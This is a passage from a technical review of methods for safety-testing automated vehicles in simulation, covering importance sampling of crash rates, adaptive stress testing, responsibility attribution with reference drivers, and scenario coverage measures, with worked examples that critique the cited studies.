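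A run without a crash scores zero. A crash brings a penalty that grows with its weight, i.e. with how common it is in natural traffic compared with the network's traffic. To minimise the penalty, the network has to make the naturally common kinds of crash frequent in its own traffic too. No one has to decide by hand which manoeuvres to reward.

The choice of b turned out to matter a great deal. In on-policy training, a network generates its own training runs, so b is the same as q. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate. A made-up case shows how that can happen. Take a kind of crash with a natural probability of one in a million:

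- If the network's traffic produces it once in 1,000 runs, its weight is 0.001 and the expected penalty per run is 0.001 × 0.001², or 10⁻⁹.
- If the traffic produces it once in a billion runs, its weight is 1,000 and the expected penalty is 10⁻⁹ × 1,000², or 0.001.

In theory, the penalty for neglecting the crash is a million times larger. But a once-in-a-billion crash never occurs in training, so the actual penalty is zero. Training can therefore steer the network away from the crashes it samples badly.

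Feng and colleagues prove that the best training traffic would be roughly inversely proportional to the network's own, so it would concentrate on situations that the network's traffic rarely includes. They instead took all training runs from a simpler, fixed traffic in which the selected vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre with probability 0.01 at each critical moment and otherwise behaves naturally. This isn't optimal, but the network can't influence which crashes it is trained on, and the resulting estimates agreed with those from natural traffic.

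### Thirty crashes, and what they buy

In the basic experiment, a simulated driving system covered 400 metres of a two-lane highway in each run. It crashed about once in six million runs in natural traffic (a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷) and, before weighting, about once in 310 runs in the trained traffic (3.21 × 10⁻³). Reaching a set precision took 1.9 × 10⁸ runs in natural traffic and an average of 9.1 × 10⁴ in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

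The precision measure is the relative half-width, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. Feng and colleagues stop when it reaches 0.3 at 90 percent confidence. For natural traffic, the number of runs this takes follows from the crash probability p alone. The standard error after n runs is about √(p/n), and a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side:

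1.645 × √(p/n) / p = 0.3, so n = (1.645 / 0.3)² / p ≈ 30 / p

With p = 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, this gives the reported 1.9 × 10⁸ runs, enough to expect about 30 crashes. The result is still coarse, since any crash rate between about 1.1 and 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ would fit. A tester could not use it to distinguish two software versions whose crash rates differ by 20 percent. Narrowing the relative half-width to 0.1 would take nine times as many runs.

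The same formula also gives a rough idea of how many extra runs unequal weights require. Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of runs needed fell only by a factor of about 2,000. If all crashes had had the same weight, 30 crashes would have been enough, which would have taken about 9,400 runs. The estimate actually needed 91,000 runs, which contain about 290 crashes.

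| Simulated road and distance per run | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Two-lane highway, 4 km | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

The 25 km trips are about as long as an average American's drive to work. Nearly all of them contained at least one critical moment, so the training program could discard only 9 percent of the runs, but it discarded 99.8 percent of the time steps. The reduction factor was less than half the factor for the 4 km trips, perhaps because more critical moments mean more ratios to multiply. The tester still has to simulate only 45,000 km instead of more than 42 million. The roundabout is a copy of a busy one in Germany. It matters because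 earlier methods could not handle such dense interactions.

The trained traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining, with a saving of about a thousandfold. Feng and colleagues later used the method with a real car on test tracks.

A comparison with 234 million runs in natural traffic tested whether the weighted results were unbiased. The two agreed within the precision of the experiment on the crash rate, the types of crash, the speed differences at impact and several measures of near misses. But at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷, the 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes, enough to check the overall rate to within roughly 27 percent and the rate of each crash type much less closely. An error of a factor of two in the rate of an uncommon type could easily have gone unnoticed.

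### When the stand-in drives differently

To judge whether a cut-in is critical, the program has to predict how the vehicle under test will react. The tester usually can't inspect the vehicle's software, so the program uses a surrogate model, a stand-in for the vehicle that takes little compute to run. A common choice is the intelligent driver model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing.

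If the surrogate brakes later than the real system, the program wastes runs on cut-ins that the system handles easily. If it brakes earlier, the program runs too few of the cut-ins in which the system would crash. The tester can use the results so far to correct for the mismatch, either in the analysis or when choosing later runs. Jingxuan Yang of Tsinghua University has led several attempts at this.

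In *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) correct the results after the runs, without changing the traffic. A control variate is a quantity that varies from run to run but whose true average the tester already knows. If its average in the sample differs from the known average, the tester can work out how far off the crash estimate is likely to be.

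Suppose half of the runs come from traffic built around a cautious surrogate and half from traffic built around a reckless one. For each run, the tester calculates Z, the run's probability in the first traffic divided by its probability in the mixture. The true average of Z is 1, because the probabilities in the first traffic add up to 1. If the sample average is 1.2, the sample contains, by chance, too many runs that are more likely in the first traffic. A regression over all the runs shows how the weighted crash results change with Z. If they rise by 3 × 10⁻⁶ per unit of Z, the surplus of 0.2 has inflated the estimated crash rate by 0.6 × 10⁻⁶, and the tester subtracts that amount.

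With the best possible regression coefficients, the variance is no larger than if the tester had kept only the runs from the best surrogate's traffic. This makes it fairly safe to include several surrogates without knowing which one resembles the vehicle, because a bad one wastes little more than its own runs.

Using every step would require too many control variates. The program can draw on a different surrogate at each step, and every sequence of choices needs its own Z. With ten surrogates and ten steps a second, a ten-second run has 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any regression. Yang and colleagues therefore use only the critical steps, which makes their control variates "sparse". They group the runs by their number of critical steps and fit a separate regression to each group. With three surrogates and two critical steps, there are only nine combinations.

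They tried the method on an overtaking scene. A car is stuck behind a slower one and may cut in front of the vehicle under test, which is approaching in the next lane. Reaching a relative half-width of 0.1 took 55,000 runs in natural traffic, 385 in the dangerous traffic, and 12 after the adjustment. Over 100 repetitions, the adjustment reduced the number of runs by a factor of 28 on average.

I would be a mistake to expect this elsewhere.

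## Simulation that searches for failures

A developer who wants to find faults rather than estimate a crash rate can use a more direct method than importance sampling. A program simulates one situation, checks how close the vehicle came to crashing, and uses the result to choose a more dangerous situation to simulate next.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, separate three tasks. With x for a simulated run and P(x) for its probability in natural traffic, they are:

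- Falsification: find any run x that ends in a failure.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the failing run with the highest P(x).
- Failure probability estimation: add up P(x) over all failing runs.

Falsification usually takes much less computation than estimating a probability, because the program can stop at the first crash. But the probability of one crash, even the most likely one, is a poor guide to the total probability of crashing. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of one in a billion, and a million other crashes are each a tenth as likely. The total is then about one in 10,000. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure.

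If crashes are rare, random attempts may never produce one, so the program needs a score that shows how close each run came to a crash. A common choice is the smallest distance between the vehicle and another road user during the run. If the vehicle misses by 5 metres in one run and by 1 metre in another, the program tries variations on the second.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification on its own often produces useless crashes. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) note that a search can almost always reach some failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment. They developed adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, and used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system.

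The method treats the simulation as a game played in turns. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, which sets every value that would otherwise be random, such as a pedestrian's change of speed or an error in a sensor reading. The vehicle's software responds, and the next turn begins. Because nothing is left to chance, the same disturbances always produce the same run, so the program can repeat them to return to a moment that seems likely to lead to a failure.

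A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the choices to earn the highest total reward. The standard reward, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) sets it out, has three parts:

- If the run reaches a failure, the program receives a fixed reward, usually zero.
- If the run ends without one, it receives minus the distance by which it missed.
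- At every other step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is negative and falls as the disturbance becomes less likely.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. Their logarithms add up to −6.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.001. Another crash needs a single swerve with a probability of 0.0001, whose logarithm is −9.2. The algorithm ranks the first crash higher because it is ten times as likely.

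### The pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their simulated car approaches a crossing at 25 miles per hour. It uses the intelligent driver model, which they modified so that the car stops for the nearest pedestrian on the road but ignores anyone still on the pavement. For each pedestrian, the program chooses six numbers per time step: two accelerations, and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The most likely value of each is zero, so a typical pedestrian walks straight ahead at a steady speed.

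A run without a crash loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre left between the car and the pedestrian. Ending 3 metres away scores about −13,000 and ending 8 metres away about −18,000, so the algorithm can improve before it has caused any crash. The penalties for unlikely disturbances totalled less than 200 points in each published crash. Any such crash therefore scores higher than any miss, and the algorithm can concentrate on making the crash more likely.

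Koren and colleagues used a penalty of log(1 + M) instead of the actual log-probability, where M measures how far the disturbance is from the expected one, in standard deviations. This can change which path ranks highest. Under their bell-curve model, two disturbances of one standard deviation each are more likely than a single one of two standard deviations. But the two small ones have a total penalty of 1.39, while the large one has a penalty of only 1.10, so the search may rank a sudden swerve above a more likely gradual turn.

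Using deep reinforcement learning, the program found a crash in each of three set-ups within about a million simulation steps. Koren and colleagues blame a pedestrian for two of the crashes, where the penalties for unlikely disturbances were 62 and 52 points. In the remaining set-up, the pedestrian started further back and walked almost normally, so the penalty was only 1.7 points. They blame the car for this crash because it didn't react until the pedestrian had stepped onto the road, and they suggest making it monitor the area beyond the kerb. The most likely crash was also the only useful one here, but the reward doesn't guarantee that.

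They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the promising branches. They report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 percent as many steps as tree search. That is true of the two set-ups in which the pedestrian was to blame, but the figure was 43 percent in the other set-up. For these comparisons, they multiplied the average length of a tree search by 100 to allow for repeats. A single tree search in that last set-up took about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the 800,000 for deep reinforcement learning.

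### Searches since 2025

A search for failures can start from real crashes. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, took 143 crashes between passenger cars from a Chinese database and built a scenario from the most common type, a rear-end collision. The scenario is set on a straight, dry road in clear daylight and varies each car's speed, the gap between them, and how hard the car in front brakes. Dividing the ranges of these four quantities into steps gives 60,480 concrete scenarios. The study tested Apollo 7.0, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

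Zhou's program changes one of the four numbers to get a nearby scenario it has not yet run, and continues from there if the result is more dangerous. It sometimes accepts a less dangerous scenario to avoid getting stuck among near-copies of one crash. Of its 11,000 tests, 23 percent ended in a crash, compared with 4.4 percent for random choice and 13.5 percent for a genetic algorithm, which creates new scenarios from the most dangerous earlier ones.

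Zhou also reports that the search found 97 percent of the crash scenarios, and defines the total as all those found by any of the four methods compared. The published figures contradict that definition, since the four methods' shares of the harmless scenarios add up to only 56 percent, when they should add up to at least 100. The figures are consistent if the total is the whole grid and the other three methods ran about 15,000 tests each. In that case the grid contains about 2,600 crash scenarios and the search missed only about 80, a better result than the paper claims. A grid this small can be run in full, so it is useful for checking a search method.

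*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of the same version of Apollo, using that software's source code to design the tests. The planner sorts situations into 14 types, such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights. The researchers combined 30 of the possible transitions between types with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other car. A genetic algorithm then varied that car's position, movement and speed.

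Kim and colleagues recorded 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, of which at most 113 were crashes. In the others, the car stopped and never moved again, failed to reach its destination, or failed to carry out an emergency manoeuvre. One fault arose because the planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 metres apart. Two lanes on the test map had centres 3.88 metres apart, so the car couldn't reach its exit lane and stopped. They patched four of the faults, which then disappeared. In a separate nine-hour comparison, their full method found ten distinct faults and random testing found four.

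A third approach uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until realistic traffic trajectories remain. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a push at each step that steers a few selected vehicles towards a collision with the car under test. To keep the traffic close to normal, they penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pushed and ordinary traffic. This is the average, over the generated runs, of the natural logarithm of each run's probability with the pushes divided by its probability without them. A value of 3 would mean that the runs are typically about 20 times as probable with the pushes as without them.

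The divergence grows with the square of the push, so one hard push increases it more than several gentle ones that add up to the same amount. The method also shifts the vehicles towards a planned arrangement once partway through, and the formula does not account for that shift.

Guo and colleagues ran the method on recorded city scenes from the nuScenes dataset and averaged the results over seven random seeds. The car under test crashed in 60 percent of runs. With STRIVE, the most successful of five earlier generators, it crashed in 51 percent, and the traffic was less realistic by their measure. They also compared three planners at a fixed intensity. A lane-following planner and the intelligent driver model each crashed in 51 percent of runs, and a partly learned planner called BITS crashed in 26 percent. BITS could easily be more dangerous than the other two despite crashing about half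 as often, because its average impact speed was about 20 metres per second, compared with about 2 for the others.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

Many of the crashes these searches find may not be the vehicle's fault, which is the same objection Li and colleagues raise against critical scenarios. In the most severe case in Zhou's grid, the vehicle is travelling at 16.5 metres per second, and a car 13.5 metres ahead is travelling at 5.5 metres per second and braking. If the vehicle takes half a second to react, it then has to brake at 11 metres per second squared, which is too hard for ordinary tyres. A crash in this case counts the same as one that gentle braking would have prevented.

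Other crashes are physically avoidable but depend on absurd behaviour by another road user. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) acknowledges that unrealistic changes, such as excessive speeds for the other cars, could force any test to fail. A likelihood term or a divergence penalty makes such behaviour rarer, but neither checks whether the vehicle under test could have avoided the crash.

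Some testers therefore count only crashes that meet a set rule. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (*Dynasto*, 2026) count a crash as valid only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. They trained a simulated attacker with this rule in its reward, then replayed its successful attacks from different starting positions and speeds. In tests of two driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway, the two steps together found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the trained attacker alone.

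Their safe distance, in metres, is:

(v² − u²) / 10 + 0.2v + 5

Here v is the speed of the vehicle behind and u the speed of the one in front. The formula assumes that both can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the vehicle behind reacts in 0.2 seconds. It is strict because it allows for the car in front braking to a stop immediately after cutting in. The rule removes unfair tests, but it can also remove real failures. For a cut-in with speeds of 25 and 20 metres per second, for example, the formula gives 32.5 metres. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, holds its speed and is hit, the rule discards the crash as that car's fault, even though the vehicle could have avoided it by braking very gently.

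### Assigning responsibility with a reference driver

Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether a competent driver would have avoided the same crash. They keep the attacking car's path fixed and repeat the run with a reference driver in place of the planner under test. The crash counts against the planner only if the reference driver avoids it.

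The paper's main reference driver comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. This driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, and never steers. The paper applies this test to crashes from its own generator, CARS, and from three others, including STRIVE. The planner under test was an experimental diffusion model. Crash totals marked "about" were calculated from the published percentages.

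| Generator | Crashes | Avoidable for the reference driver | Time steps with implausible motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 408 | 362 (88.7%) | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | about 29 | 13 (44.8%) | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 121 (21.1%) | 73.1% |
| STRIVE | about 410 | 30 (7.3%) | 36.4% |

STRIVE came second in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, who measured realism but not whether the crashes were avoidable. The two studies used different set-ups, so their percentages can't be combined, but a generator that causes many crashes may still find few faults. The SafeSim figure is based on too few crashes to be reliable.

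Xiao and colleagues describe CARS as optimised for crashes that count against the planner, but their published reward covers only approaching and hitting the vehicle. They use the reference driver afterwards. The high share of avoidable crashes probably comes from the attackers' gentle driving. Their peak acceleration averaged 2.3 metres per second squared, compared with 29 for Bezier-CAT.

The choice of reference driver determines which crashes count as failures. Suppose a car cuts in and the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The UN reference driver needs a gap of at least 18 metres to avoid a collision, allowing for the time the brakes take to build up. A machine with the same brakes and the 0.2-second reaction time that Humeniuk and colleagues assume would need less than 13. If the car cuts in at 15 metres and the machine crashes, the crash doesn't count as a failure under the UN rule,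 because the reference driver would have crashed too. That is reasonable for a regulator who requires human-level driving, but a developer would want to know about a crash that the machine could have avoided.

The rule also counts a crash as unavoidable if the planner could have avoided it only by steering. On roundabouts, where braking alone is often not enough, the avoidable share fell to 57.5 percent. Xiao and colleagues tried two other reference models on the same 408 crashes. A Japanese model could avoid 79.7 percent of them, and a model based on formal safety distances could avoid 97.1 percent. Under all three models, 73.8 percent of the crashes were avoidable and 2.2 percent were unavoidable, so whether the remaining quarter or so count as avoidable depends on the model used.

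Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7 percent is a lower limit on the share of crashes that some response could have prevented, because a driver who can steer as well as brake has more options. This holds only if the replayed car stays within physical limits, which the published formula doesn't ensure. The formula subtracts the reference driver's braking from the planner's speed at each moment. If the planner was already braking at 4 metres per second squared and the reference driver adds 6, the replayed car slows at 10, which may make some unavoidable crashes look avoidable. Conversely, if the planner approached too fast, the reference driver starts at the same speed, so a crash that was the planner's fault may count as unavoidable.

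### From many failures to an unsafe vehicle

A high crash count doesn't show that the vehicle is unsafe, even if every crash is avoidable, because the count depends heavily on how the tester set up the search. Guo and colleagues tested the same lane-following planner with different combinations of pushes on the simulated traffic. The planner crashed in 4 percent of runs when the pushes only kept the traffic plausible, in 51 percent when they also steered it toward collisions, and in 88 percent when they only steered it toward collisions.

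Many failures are also duplicates. Kim and colleagues sorted their 520 hazardous behaviours into 156 cases, then traced these by hand to 15 causes. Humeniuk and colleagues reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 groups, using the order of events such as cut-ins and braking. Their grouping is automatic, but crashes with the same sequence of events may have different causes. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) is stricter, counting two failures as the same only if the type of failure matches and the recorded evidence fits the same cause. It produces such duplicates on purpose by varying the conditions around a known fault, which could help a developer check that a repair works in more than one case.

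The number of duplicates does not show how serious a fault is. Only two of the 520 behaviours in the SafePlanner tests were collisions with a stopped vehicle that the car was not manoeuvring around. In the one that Kim and colleagues examined, Apollo had detected the vehicle about 20 metres ahead and had room to stop, but a step that smooths the ride prevented full braking. One such crash is enough to reveal a fault that needs fixing, if the simulator is accurate. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found that some failures occur in one simulator but not in another, and that searching with several simulators at once finds more of the failures they share.

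### From a fruitless search to a safe vehicle

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The 3/R rule doesn't apply, because it needs runs drawn independently from natural traffic, and here the search program chooses them. Lee and colleagues point out that falsification generally cannot prove that no failures exist.

In the nine-hour comparison in *SafePlanner*, random testing found its fourth fault within three hours and nothing new in the remaining six. A tester with only that result might have concluded that the planner had four faults. The full method had found ten by then, and the larger campaign found 15. None of these tests could have shown how Apollo handles pedestrians or several cars at once, because each included only one other vehicle.

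The number of simulations a tester can run also affects whether a search finds failures. According to *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, an earlier tool called AV-Fuzzer found 50 failures in 1,000 simulations. If each simulation had an independent 5 percent chance of failure, a tester who could run only 20 would find nothing 36 percent of the time. *Misbehavior Forecasting* tries to find more failures in a limited number of simulations by making small changes to runs that ended in near misses.

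A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to catch a fault that existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a planner has a certain fault. If the search would catch that fault 40 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 37.5 percent. With a 90 percent catch rate, it falls to about 9 percent. The tester could estimate the catch rate by running the same search on an older version of the planner with known faults, although a new kind of fault may be harder to find.

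A vehicle can also pass a test by luck. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that approaches a green light and can drive through without changing speed, which a careful system and a reckless one would both pass. They call this false acceptance and recommend tests that a vehicle can pass only by visibly changing its behavior.

### Training on the test scenarios

Once developers have used the failures they find to improve a vehicle, the same scenarios no longer give a fair test. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their lane-following planner on the crashes they had generated. On the scenes used for tuning, failures fell by 100 percent at the lower attack intensity and by 43 percent at the higher one. On separate scenes, they fell by only 30 to 37.5 percent.

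A developer who saw only the low-intensity results from the first set would think the problem was solved. The improvement on new scenes seems real but may be based on few cases, since a fall from ten failures to seven, or from eight to five, would give exactly these percentages. Both sets also used the same generator, so the experiment doesn't show whether the planner improved at handling other kinds of attack.

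Keeping some scenarios hidden from the developers helps only until they have used the results often enough to tune the software to those too. A fresh search on each new version avoids relying on a fixed set. Lee and colleagues developed a variant called differential stress testing, which runs two systems side by side and looks for the most likely situation in which the new one fails and the old one doesn't. They used it to compare a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system with its predecessor. For a car, the same method could reveal a fault that an update introduced while fixing another.

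## Measures of scenario coverage, and what test engineers say about them

A search that finds no failures does not show how much of the operational design domain it explored. Coverage is the share of possible situations that the tests include, by some stated measure, and the choice of measure can affect the figure more than the tests do. A tester could correctly report that the same 1,024 runs achieved 100 percent coverage by one measure and less than 7 percent by another.

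### Why code coverage says little about a learned driver

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program their tests have run. Li and colleagues list the usual measures, which count instructions, branches or whole paths through the code. Suppose a program brakes if the gap is below 15 metres and otherwise holds its speed. A test at 10 metres and another at 20 together run both branches. With only the 20-metre test, the coverage report would show that the braking code had never run.

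A neural network puts every camera picture through the same multiplications and additions, whether the picture shows an empty road or a child, and has no separate branch for braking. Testing it with a single picture can therefore run practically every line of its code, which brings line coverage close to 100 percent. The underlying reason, according to Sifakis, is that the behaviour of AI systems emerges from millions of interacting parameters and not from explicit rules.

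Code coverage still helps with the parts of a driving system that engineers wrote by hand. Kim and colleagues, for example, used the source code of Apollo's planner to choose which transitions between situations to test. For the learned parts, testers measure coverage of the situations around the car instead.

### One set of runs, several percentages

The simplest such measure divides each quantity into bins and counts the bins that contain at least one test. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it for tests of the autopilot that comes with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran six kinds of scenario, such as a child running out from between vehicles, and defined five quantities:

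| Quantity | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20–50 km/h | 7 |
| Speed of the pedestrian or cyclist | 0.5–2.5 m/s | 5 |
| Angle of approach | 30–100 degrees | 8 |
| Initial distance | 10–50 m | 9 |
| Time of appearance | 0–5 s | 6 |

Chandra Shekar and Arab report 1,024 runs, although their paper also mentions 100 runs per scenario, which would make only 600. The runs covered all 35 bins, so the "scenario coverage index", the average of the five percentages, is 1.0. They describe this as 100 percent coverage of the parameter space.

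Nine runs could have achieved the same score. Distance has the most bins, nine, so a tester could use a different distance bin in each run and cover all the bins of the other four quantities in those same runs. But there are 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations of bins, or 2,520 without the time of appearance, and nine runs would cover only nine combinations.

Danger often comes from a combination of conditions. Stopping within 10 metres from 20 km/h takes gentle braking, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, and stopping within 50 metres from 50 km/h takes about 1.9. Stopping within 10 metres from 50 km/h takes 9.6, which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, even if braking starts immediately. A tester who ran only the first two cases would fill both the 50 km/h bin and the 10-metre bin without testing them together.

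A stricter measure counts combinations of two or three factors. Each of the 72 pairs of a distance and an angle needs its own run, so covering every pair takes at least 72 runs. Covering every combination of three takes at least 9 × 8 × 7 = 504. Chandra Shekar and Arab publish no figures for pairs or triples, but it is easy to calculate what 1,024 runs would cover if a program drew them evenly at random:

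| What the tester counts | Fewest runs that could cover all | Expected coverage with 1,024 random runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single bins | 9 | 100% |
| Pairs | 72 | almost exactly 100% |
| Triples of distance, angle and car speed | 504 | 87% |
| Combinations of all five | 15,120 | 6.5% |

The actual runs probably covered less. According to the paper, half of them were encounters between vehicles, which have no pedestrian or cyclist speed to vary, so only the other 512 could include any of the full combinations, at most 3.4 percent of them.

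Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87 percent of the "critical" combinations, the ones they considered most dangerous, such as a high speed with a short time to collision. The other 13 percent went untested, even though the campaign had a perfect index. The 87 percent figure is more useful than the index, but it's hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of critical combinations or the cut-off for counting as one.

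Even full coverage of all 15,120 combinations would include many tests that a careless driver could pass. If the initial distance is measured to the place where the pedestrian steps out, then in 142 of the 378 combinations of car speed, distance and time, a car that held its speed would pass that place before the pedestrian appeared. Li and colleagues would call a pass in such a test a false acceptance.

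All these percentages are also shares of a list that somebody wrote, so a factor that nobody thought to include can't lower the score. The runs varied the weather and the light, but neither is among the five quantities, so the index would still be 1.0 if every night run had been on a dry road.

### Predicting the results of tests that nobody ran

Testers can't run every combination, but they can try to predict the missing results from the tests they have run. In 2023, Tu, Suo and colleagues proposed one such method, GUARD, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They define coverage as the share of the parameter space in which a statistical model confidently predicts whether the vehicle would pass or fail.

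The model is a Gaussian process. It predicts the result at any untested point from the results of nearby tests, with a standard deviation that is larger where tests are sparse. In the experiments, the result of a run was the smallest distance between the vehicle and another road user, and a distance under 1 metre counted as a failure.

Suppose the model predicts a distance of 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. The pass mark of 1 metre is one standard deviation below the prediction, so the probability of a pass is 84 percent. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, it would be 60 percent. Tu and colleagues required a probability of 70 percent in their main comparison, so they would count this point as covered in the first case and as unknown in the second. For the next test, the program picks the point with the highest value of 0.5σ − |μ − 1|, where μ is the predicted distance and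 σ its standard deviation. This favours points where the standard deviation is large or the predicted distance is close to the pass mark.

The researchers tested a motion planner in ten kinds of simulated scenario, mostly cut-ins, lane changes and merges. Each kind had five parameters and a limit of 1,000 tests. To check the predictions, they had simulated a fine grid of points beforehand and interpolated between them.

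| Method | Coverage | Failing region correctly identified | Predicted passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four values per parameter | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Every pair of values | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Every triple of values | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

The coverage figures are all close to 90 percent, so they barely show that one method identified more than twice as much of the failing region as the others. Even with GUARD, 41 percent of that region was unknown or wrongly marked as safe. The grid did badly partly because, with five parameters, it could test only a few values of each. An earlier method divided a two-parameter scenario into 33 × 33 bins, and the same resolution with five parameters would take 39 million bins.

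The tester can also raise GUARD's coverage by lowering the required probability, without running more tests. At 50 percent, coverage is always complete, because either a pass or a failure must be at least that likely.

GUARD looks more useful for comparing two versions of a planner. When Tu and colleagues made their planner more aggressive, the estimated share of the parameter space where it failed rose from 18.5 to 24.0 percent. They could then pick out concrete tests that only the new version failed. The percentages don't measure how often a planner would fail in real driving, because an extremely unusual cut-in counts as much as an everyday one. That matters less when comparing two versions over the same parameter space.

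*Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler rule. Each tested point represents a small sphere of scenarios around it, and testing stops when the spheres fill a chosen share of the space. The number of tests needed depends heavily on how large a sphere one test is assumed to represent. With five parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, filling the space would take at least 19,000 spheres with a radius of 0.1. If the tester assumes a radius of 0.2, the minimum falls to about 600.

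Both methods rely on similar scenarios having similar results, and neither can detect a missing parameter. If a planner fails only when the sun is low, and every simulated run is set at noon, the model may make wrong predictions with high confidence. Ge and colleagues leave out the road layout, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that GUARD doesn't yet handle categories such as vehicle type. Random routes aren't enough to cover road layouts either. Li and colleagues point out that CARLA's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, so random routes will seldom include one.

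### Graphs of the relations between road users

A list of parameters also fixes the number of road users in advance, while real traffic may involve two cars or twenty. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write that coverage arguments usually concern single factors, or combinations of two or three. They propose a measure that works with any number of road users.

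One approach represents a moment in traffic as a graph, with a node for each road user and a link for each relation between two of them, such as following, driving in a neighbouring lane, or coming the other way. When one car cuts in front of another, for example, the link between them changes from "neighbour" to "leading vehicle".

Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 patterns by hand, each with two to five road users. They then used a program to search for these patterns in 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset recorded in six American cities, and in 2,050 scenes they generated in the simulator CARLA. A cut-out at an intersection, where the car ahead moves out of the lane, appeared in 8.2 percent of the real scenes but only 0.3 percent of the simulated ones. Oncoming traffic at an intersection appeared in 9.1 percent of the real scenes and 2.6 percent of the simulated ones. One car following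 another was more common in simulation, at 42.3 percent compared with 31.8 percent in the real scenes.

They also found gaps within patterns. When a car had one vehicle ahead and another in the next lane, the simulated vehicle in the next lane seldom drove at 12 to 15 metres per second, although real ones often did. The simulated traffic came from one script, so these results do not show the limits of what CARLA can simulate. But testers can use a list of missing situations to decide what to test next, which they cannot do with a single percentage.

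The graphs also show roughly how incomplete the list of patterns is. The 18 patterns accounted for 62 percent of the road users in the two datasets, so more than a third fit none of them. Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of numbers, with similar graphs getting similar numbers, so that unusual scenes could be found without naming a pattern first.

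This can reveal an unlisted arrangement of cars, but not a factor that the graphs leave out, such as rain or gestures. The graphs contain things like speeds, lanes and distances, so Koopman's examples of a road worker with a portable stop sign and a pedestrian leaning on a fixed one could produce identical graphs.

### A minimum set of tests

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several of these measures. They define a minimum scenario set as the smallest set of tests that meets four conditions:

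- Every chosen combination of bins has at least a set number of tests.
- There are tests at the edges of the bins, where behaviour may change.
- Every combination of two or three influential factors occurs.
- Every known malfunction has its own tests.

The malfunctions come from a structured analysis in which the engineer asks, for each action of the control system, what happens if it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or too short or long. This may reveal hazards that nobody would have put on a list of road conditions, but only for actions the engineer has included.

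Arab and colleagues also calculate how many tests each combination needs. To be 1 − δ confident that the measured success rate is within ε of the true one, it takes

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

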